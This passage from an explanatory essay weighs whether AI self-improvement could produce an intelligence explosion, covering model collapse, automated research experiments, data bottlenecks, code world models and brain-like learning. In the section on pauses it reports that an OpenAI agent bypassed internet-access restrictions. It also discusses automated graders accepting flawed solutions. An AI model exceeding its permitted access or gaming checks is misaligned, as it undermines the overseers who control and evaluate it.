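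This helps explain why Naam disagrees. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his view in September as that progress showed no sign yet of accelerating. Epoch AI's index gave this view some support, since the best available model's score had risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024. METR's report seriously challenges his view, but it covers a single company and relies largely on secret evidence.

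Even if METR is right, doubling the speed of research is not necessarily an explosion. A company could double its pace by adopting a good tool and then stay at the new pace. In an explosion, research keeps getting faster without needing ever more staff and chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this with a "reproduction number", like the one used for epidemics, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones later. A system can progress rapidly while its number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

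Noahpinion also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. METR, however, saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

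### Can a system learn from its own output?

The growth model leaves out training data, which a self-improving system needs. The easiest data to get is text written by earlier models, but training only on such text can ruin a network.

For example, suppose one in every 1,000 words of human text is "marzipan", and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If the model writes 1,000 words, there is a 37% chance that "marzipan" won't be among them. If it's missing, a successor trained only on that text will never use the word, and neither will any model trained on the successor's output. Larger samples delay the loss but don't prevent it. Rare facts and unusual styles can disappear in the same way, and each generation's errors become training data for the next.

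Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this with a small language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained each generation on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. But when they kept 10% of the original human data in each round, the models deteriorated only slightly.

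Hector Zenil (2026) makes a more general argument in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*. He models repeated self-training mathematically, with the share of outside data shrinking towards zero. He proves that such a system loses diversity, because each finite sample misses something, and drifts from the truth, because nothing corrects it. He concludes that it won't reach superintelligence by training itself, and proposes adding methods that search for explicit programs to explain the data. This is close to the argument for a limit in the first section, since Zenil thinks that learning statistical patterns isn't enough to discover the mechanism that produced them.

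The proof depends on the outside data running out, and developers don't have to let that happen. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of models, either replacing the old data with new text each time or adding the new text to the old data. Replacing the data made the models steadily worse, but adding to it prevented the collapse. They also proved, for a simple mathematical model, that adding data keeps the error below a fixed limit, however many generations follow.

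Checking the output also helps. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) found that models could learn from generated data without collapsing if a good enough checker first removed the bad examples. A check adds outside information. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman by playing against itself because the rules determined who won each game. Zenil replies that an imperfect checker can produce a similar collapse. This is a fair concern for software, where a program can pass every test and still not do what its users want. But it doesn't rule out progress when the checks are good.

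Naam lists chess, Go, formal mathematics and parts of computer science as fields with reliable automatic checks. In formal mathematics, for example, a computer can verify proofs written in the language Lean. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic used Claude to shorten a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A computer can check both versions, though a mathematician would struggle to read either.

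AI research is only partly like this. A program can measure how fast a model trains, or how well it predicts text, within minutes or hours. But finding out whether a new design works better at full size may take an entire training run, and nobody has an automatic test of good judgement. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that, in the near term, self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow, easily checked abilities than in AI capabilities generally. In medicine or business, a check can mean waiting months for patients or customers to respond. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that faster computers can't shorten the time this kind of real-world practice takes.

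### Pauses and political limits

Companies and governments can also slow the loop deliberately. In August 2026, OpenAI suspended some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. In September, after one of its agents bypassed restrictions on internet access, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

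In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

To slow down together, rival AI developers would need a common measure of how fast their models are improving. Mowshowitz reports that in November OpenAI proposed measuring how well models predict text after the first stage of training, published its own models' history on this measure and asked other companies to publish theirs. This measure would miss gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later in training.

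Other limits on the pace apply whether or not the companies agree to them. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If AI progress still depends heavily on additional chips, such cancellations slow it down no matter how good the automated researchers become.

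## Could automated research supply what learning by association lacks?

Even if learning by association keeps language models from becoming superintelligent, they might be good enough at AI research to find a learning method that builds accurate world models from little data. A system trained with that method would not have this limit. Finding the method might not require much knowledge of the outside world, because a learning method is a fairly short program that researchers can test on a computer.

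Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, made this argument to Transformer. His example was continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use. Scaling up a language model might not produce this ability directly, he said, but the model "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher". He doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks it will be too hard for language models to get beyond the general approach to AI that produced them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

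Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI in January 2026, has founded Core Automation on a bet like the one Marblestone describes. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company plans to automate its own research and to develop learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### Can AI systems do original research?

Finding a new learning method would take original research, and AI agents did this badly in one of the most careful tests so far. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model normally receives.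 The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, web access, rented chips and $3,000 to spend on the model. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments, although most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed had expected them to get stuck. The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering. They started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors', but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Dropping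 ideas so early is a serious weakness in a search for a new paradigm, since a new idea may do badly until someone has worked on it for a while.

The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading. But an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own software made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. They also say they don't know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research, as opposed to steadily improving a score.

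AI agents do much better when they have a score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying under pressure and agreeing with a user's mistakes, in small language models. For each behaviour, five agents worked for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing each with about 30 minutes of training on a single chip, and sharing their results. The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

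Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents beat the best human idea for each one after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents had an advantage, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

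Most of the agents' methods were also familiar. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 98% were versions of one approach from the literature. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the agents found some that the judge rated as more novel than the human ideas. These did at least as well on the original tests, but in a separate audit one did much better than the familiar method and another did worse. So agents can go beyond familiar methods when required to, at least within a well-defined problem.

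Other systems have found new designs for the network itself. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports 105 AI-designed versions of linear attention, a cheaper form of the mechanism that lets a transformer relate tokens to one another. A Russian news report, *ИИ самостоятельно разработал 105 архитектур нейросетей* (2026), says the search took 1,773 experiments. The best design beat the average score of an existing one, DeltaNet, by 0.97 percentage points, compared with 0.34 points for Mamba2, a strong human design. The largest models in these tests had only 1.3 billion parameters. ASI-Evolve also produced reinforcement-learning algorithms that beat a widely used one by up to 12.5 points on a set of mathematics problems.

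All of these improve existing methods, and none is a general way of learning from far less data. However, AI agents may be better suited to searching for such a method than to answering the questions that Kirgis and colleagues set, because sample efficiency is fairly easy to score. An agent can train a small network on a fixed amount of text and measure what it has learned. The BabyLM contest, which began in 2023, already tests people's ideas this way, using at most 100 million words. But agents might spend their time on small refinements, or find a method that works only in small networks.

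### Would a method found in a data centre work elsewhere?

AI systems could develop a new learning method using code and mathematics, but a superintelligence would also have to learn jobs such as running a hospital. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the method would probably carry over to such jobs, because learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks do. The algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, even though a network trained to play chess can't play Go. Researchers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. The human brain is another example, since it evolved among hunters on the savannah and can learn string theory.

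Reed draws the opposite lesson from evolution. Evolution had a varied set of real problems to test learning algorithms on, and he asks how automated researchers could tell which of two algorithms was better without one. Forethought answers that companies could develop an algorithm on some digital tasks and then test it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and badly designed government computer systems, along with a few tasks from the physical world. Evolution produced brains capable of abstract mathematics without ever testing for it, so companies that deliberately test for transfer should do better.

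Forethought's examples partly reflect selection, since people remember the algorithms that transferred. AlphaZero also transferred between similar games. Chess and Go both have fixed rules, a fully visible board and a clear winner, and AlphaZero could play millions of games of each. Nobody can run a hospital millions of times to see which decisions work. Success on a wide range of digital tasks would be good evidence that an algorithm was general, but weaker evidence if all those tasks allowed easy, unlimited retries.

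### Would the research run short of data?

A company can be short of data in quantity, quality or coverage. It may need more of the kind of data it already has, such as encyclopedia articles. It may need better examples of the same skills, such as expert solutions to harder problems. Or it may have no examples of a skill at all, such as operating the machines in a factory.

Forethought thinks that shortages of data could significantly delay when AI systems match human researchers. For example, there is plenty of code to learn from, but much less data that shows good judgement about which research to pursue. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were weak in this kind of judgement.

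Beyond that point, Forethought considers a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms and data drive progress while the stock of computers stays fixed. It doesn't expect the amount of data to be a problem, because better software needs less data to reach the same capability and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

The lack of training material on new inventions would be a bigger problem. When AI systems first match human researchers, they will probably still learn less from each example than people do, and make up for it with speed, numbers and a vast amount of human writing. Today's models understand transformers because they have read millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use them. If AI systems invent a replacement, no such material will exist for it yet. They may then understand their own invention less well than they understood the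 transformer, and fall behind human researchers again. Forethought calls this effect the "paradigm tax".

AI systems could write the tutorials they need themselves. The earlier experiments with differently worded biographies suggest this would work for simple facts. But rewording a description of a technique doesn't reveal how the technique behaves in new conditions. Someone has to try it and record what happens, which takes time and computing power that AI companies don't need to use when people have already written about a technique.

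Data quality is a problem because companies currently rely largely on people to improve it. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Once AI systems are better than every expert, they will have no one to copy. Forethought describes two ways for them to produce better examples. A model could think about a problem for a long time, and developers could then train its successor to give the same answer quickly. AI systems could also set problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, and learn from their successful attempts. Forethought expects both methods to work, but to take more effort than copying people.

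### Is the handicap the same at every stage?

Forethought concludes that these problems would slow an intelligence explosion but would not stop it from accelerating, because the handicap is roughly the same at every stage. Without human examples, getting from a human-level system to a better one is harder, and getting from that system to the next is harder by about the same amount. If each step would have been quicker than the one before, that remains true even if every step takes 50% longer. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

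The growth model in the previous section can test this. In that model, if r is 1.2 and there is no handicap, each doubling of software efficiency takes 11% less time than the one before. In the middle column below, every doubling takes 1.5 times as long as it would with no handicap. In the last column, the multiplier starts at 1.5 and rises by 20% with each doubling.

| Doubling | Months, no handicap | Months, constant handicap | Months, growing handicap |
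|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Second | 5.3 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Third | 4.8 | 7.1 | 10.3 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 6.4 | 11.0 |

Forethought's reasoning is correct for a constant handicap, which delays progress but doesn't stop it from accelerating. A growing handicap can reverse the acceleration. Progress stops accelerating if the handicap grows by more than about 12% per doubling when r is 1.2, or about 41% when r is 2. Forethought's conclusion is therefore fairly safe if returns to research are high, but not if r is only just above 1.

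The handicap could well grow. The first technique that AI systems invented would build on methods that people have written about at length, but later ones might build on techniques that no person had explained. Results may also take longer. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures of AI systems appear only during work that lasts days, so finding a remedy could take many long experiments instead of hundreds of half-hour ones. They propose training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, so that researchers run only the promising ones. They mainly worry that alignment research will fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. But capabilities that appear only in long tasks are also slow to measure.

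The handicap could also shrink. Forethought points out that the paradigm tax would disappear if AI systems became as sample-efficient as people, because they could then learn a new technique from a short description. It adds that training data in many areas is already close to the quality of the best human work. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the difficulty of going beyond human examples may be small. Nobody can yet measure how the handicap changes, because no AI system has gone far enough beyond human research.

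Forethought considers a shortage of computing power the more serious threat. It thinks an intelligence explosion could very plausibly fail if many algorithmic advances work only in larger and larger training runs, since this might halve r.

### Skills that need practice

Reed doubts that automated AI research would quickly produce superintelligence outside computing, even if the research went well. He thinks AI systems become good at what they have a chance to practise. As evidence he cites Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, which says one engineer spends a week on each task to correct a single weakness noticed in a leading model. Reed sees no reason why this piecemeal process should end just because AI systems take over the research.

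Forethought would reply that the process reflects the inefficiency of today's algorithms. A much better learner would need no more experience of a job than a person does, and could cope with equally messy data. Reed answers that even an extremely efficient learner cannot learn without data. For most jobs, AI companies have advice and commentary, not records of people doing the work. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because the code that people leave behind is the work itself.

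Forethought thinks companies could collect the missing records quickly. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience per job. Employers might refuse, because their private knowledge gives them an advantage over competitors. But an AI company could offer them more money than that knowledge is worth to them, or train a system that only the employer could use. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI systems would learn to do most of the work within a year of the explosion.

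Reed considered a similar plan, in which an AI company builds its own factories and has the workers wear cameras. He thinks this might happen but would be very expensive, and that progress would then depend on how fast the company could operate in the real economy. Reed and Forethought both expect AI systems to need data from real work. Forethought thinks collecting it would take months. Reed gives no figure, but he calls the process laborious and painful, and hopes it will prevent a sudden leap.

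Simulated practice might avoid the need for real data, but Reed thinks a system inside a data centre couldn't tell whether a better score in a simulation meant it was better at the job. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. He calls the likely result a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Simulations also can't contain information that doesn't exist until people act. For example, customers may not yet know what they will pay for a product they have never seen.

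Forethought replies that AI systems could build realistic simulations from the internet, from experts and from companies that already use AI, and could check the results on some real tasks. This reply is more convincing for work with well-understood rules. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that supports Reed's side, points out that AI systems can teach themselves games such as Go because games, unlike reality, are simulations by design. It also mentions that the astronauts who landed on the Moon had trained exhaustively in simulators. That example partly supports Forethought, since the simulators prepared people for something no one had done before. This worked because engineers already understood the relevant physics and had learned the rest from expensive failures.

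### A cheese that takes a year to ripen

Suppose a dairy wants to develop a new hard cheese that tastes best after 12 months. It makes several batches with different recipes, waits a year, tastes them, and uses the results to choose the next recipes. People need ten rounds to get it right and spend a month between rounds studying the results. The table uses invented figures to show what better AI could save.

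| Who develops the cheese | Rounds | Months per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 13 | 130 months |
| AI that studies the results instantly but learns no more from them | 10 | 12 | 120 months |
| AI that learns much more from each round | 3 | 12 | 36 months |
| The same AI with enough dairies to try every promising recipe at once | 1 | 12 | 12 months |

Faster thinking saves less than a year here, while better learning saves another seven years. This supports Forethought's emphasis on sample efficiency. But the cheese has to age for a year before anyone can judge its final taste, so 12 months is the minimum unless an earlier measurement predicts that taste. The acidity after six weeks might predict it. If the dairy has kept good records, an AI system could find the connection in an afternoon and reject most bad recipes after six weeks. But for a recipe unlike any in the records,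 someone would have to wait a year to find out whether the connection still held.

Recording 1,000 cheesemakers for four months would produce about 300 years of footage, but it would help less than its length suggests. The footage would show cheeses of every age, but no single cheese from milk to maturity. The learner would therefore have to connect each ripe cheese with whatever someone had written down about it a year earlier.

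Delays like this one would hold back some uses of AI for years without preventing all the dangerous ones. Hacking, for example, often gives feedback within seconds.

### Writing the world model as a program

A system that can write down a world model may not need a new learning method. A code world model is a program, written by a language model, that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. A planner runs the program to compare possible sequences of actions. The language model might write the program largely by association, but the program follows exact rules, and anyone can inspect and test it.

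Suppose pressing a key in an unfamiliar game moves a block three squares to the right, where it meets a wall. Two programs could fit this observation: one always moves the block three squares, and the other moves it until it hits a wall. An agent can test which is right by pressing the key when the wall is more than three squares away. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) notes that many models may be consistent with what an agent has seen after only a few moves. The paper describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3 that keeps its current theory of a game as Python code, which it can test, correct and use for planning. The agent also has instructions to replace special cases with simpler rules as evidence accumulates, which should make its code more like a general model of the game.

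Code world models have worked well in games. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a 2025 method in which Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model turn a game's written rules into a Python simulator. A standard search algorithm then used the simulator to choose moves. The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine of ten games, four of which the researchers had invented. The simulators that GPT-6 Astra wrote for the ARC-AGI-3 games were also code world models.

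Other systems work out the rules from experience. *Agentic World Modeling* describes WorldCoder (2024), which builds a Python model by interacting with its environment. This lets it learn from less experience and adapt to a new environment by editing the code. Another 2024 system, GIF-MCTS, has a language model propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that best explain recorded events. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) also recovers a program from recordings of states and actions. When a prediction fails, someone can find and correct the faulty rule, whereas a neural network would need retraining. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that these methods can take a lot of computation, because the language model must repeatedly write, revise and consult its simulators.

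Researchers at Meta use the same name for a different idea. According to *Code World Model* (2026), they trained a language model on records of running programs so that the network itself would learn to predict what code does. Their world model is inside the network, and no one can read its rules directly.

An exact program can still be wrong. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes a system that accepts a simulator only if it runs without breaking certain declared rules, such as a rule that objects can't vanish. These checks would catch a program that contradicted itself, but not one whose declared rules were false. The paper says that its system "writes down what can be told". That includes the rules of a board game, but nobody can state all the rules by which the microbes in a ripening cheese affect one another. A program simulating the cheese would contain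 many guesses, and the dairy would still have to wait to find out which were right.

Even with this restriction, a system that learns by association can build a world model outside its network wherever the rules are simple enough to write down.

### A different method could arrive suddenly

Byrnes agrees that language models will never become superintelligent, but he expects superintelligence anyway. He thinks people will discover a more brain-like method, and that language models will help only as other research tools do. His main evidence is the human cortex, which seems to use roughly the same learning algorithm for everything from vision to running a company. The algorithm has to be simple enough for the genome to specify, yet neuroscientists still disagree about how it works.

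Byrnes expects the new method to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes dangerous. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, which gave them a great deal of human knowledge before they could work things out for themselves. A brain-like system would have to work out almost everything, much as AlphaZero had to discover how to play chess well. Byrnes thinks a system that could reach human understanding could go beyond it with little further research. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of work and about two calendar years, even without recursive self-improvement, which could make it faster still.

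We can check Byrnes's guess that a single gaming graphics card would be enough by comparing the card with the brain. By one rough estimate, a brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. That much computation would cost about $200,000, and is only a fortieth of the computation in the earlier example of training a network on 20 trillion tokens. Memory is harder to account for, because storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 3,000 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte card. His guess is therefore right only if a computer can manage with far less detail than the brain contains.

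Critics also doubt that such a profitable method could have gone undiscovered for so long. Byrnes replies that simple ideas are sometimes overlooked for a long time, as wheels on suitcases were. Others point out that several designs quite different from the transformer perform about as well but not much better, which suggests that no great improvement remains to be found. However, those designs all learn in much the same way, so their similar results are weak evidence about a method that learns differently. The brain shows that learning from far less data is possible, but researchers may still be far from working out how to do it.

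If Byrnes is right, a limit on language models offers little protection. He thinks tens of thousands of people or groups could train the kind of system he describes once the method was known, so governments could watch every large data centre and still miss the project that mattered.
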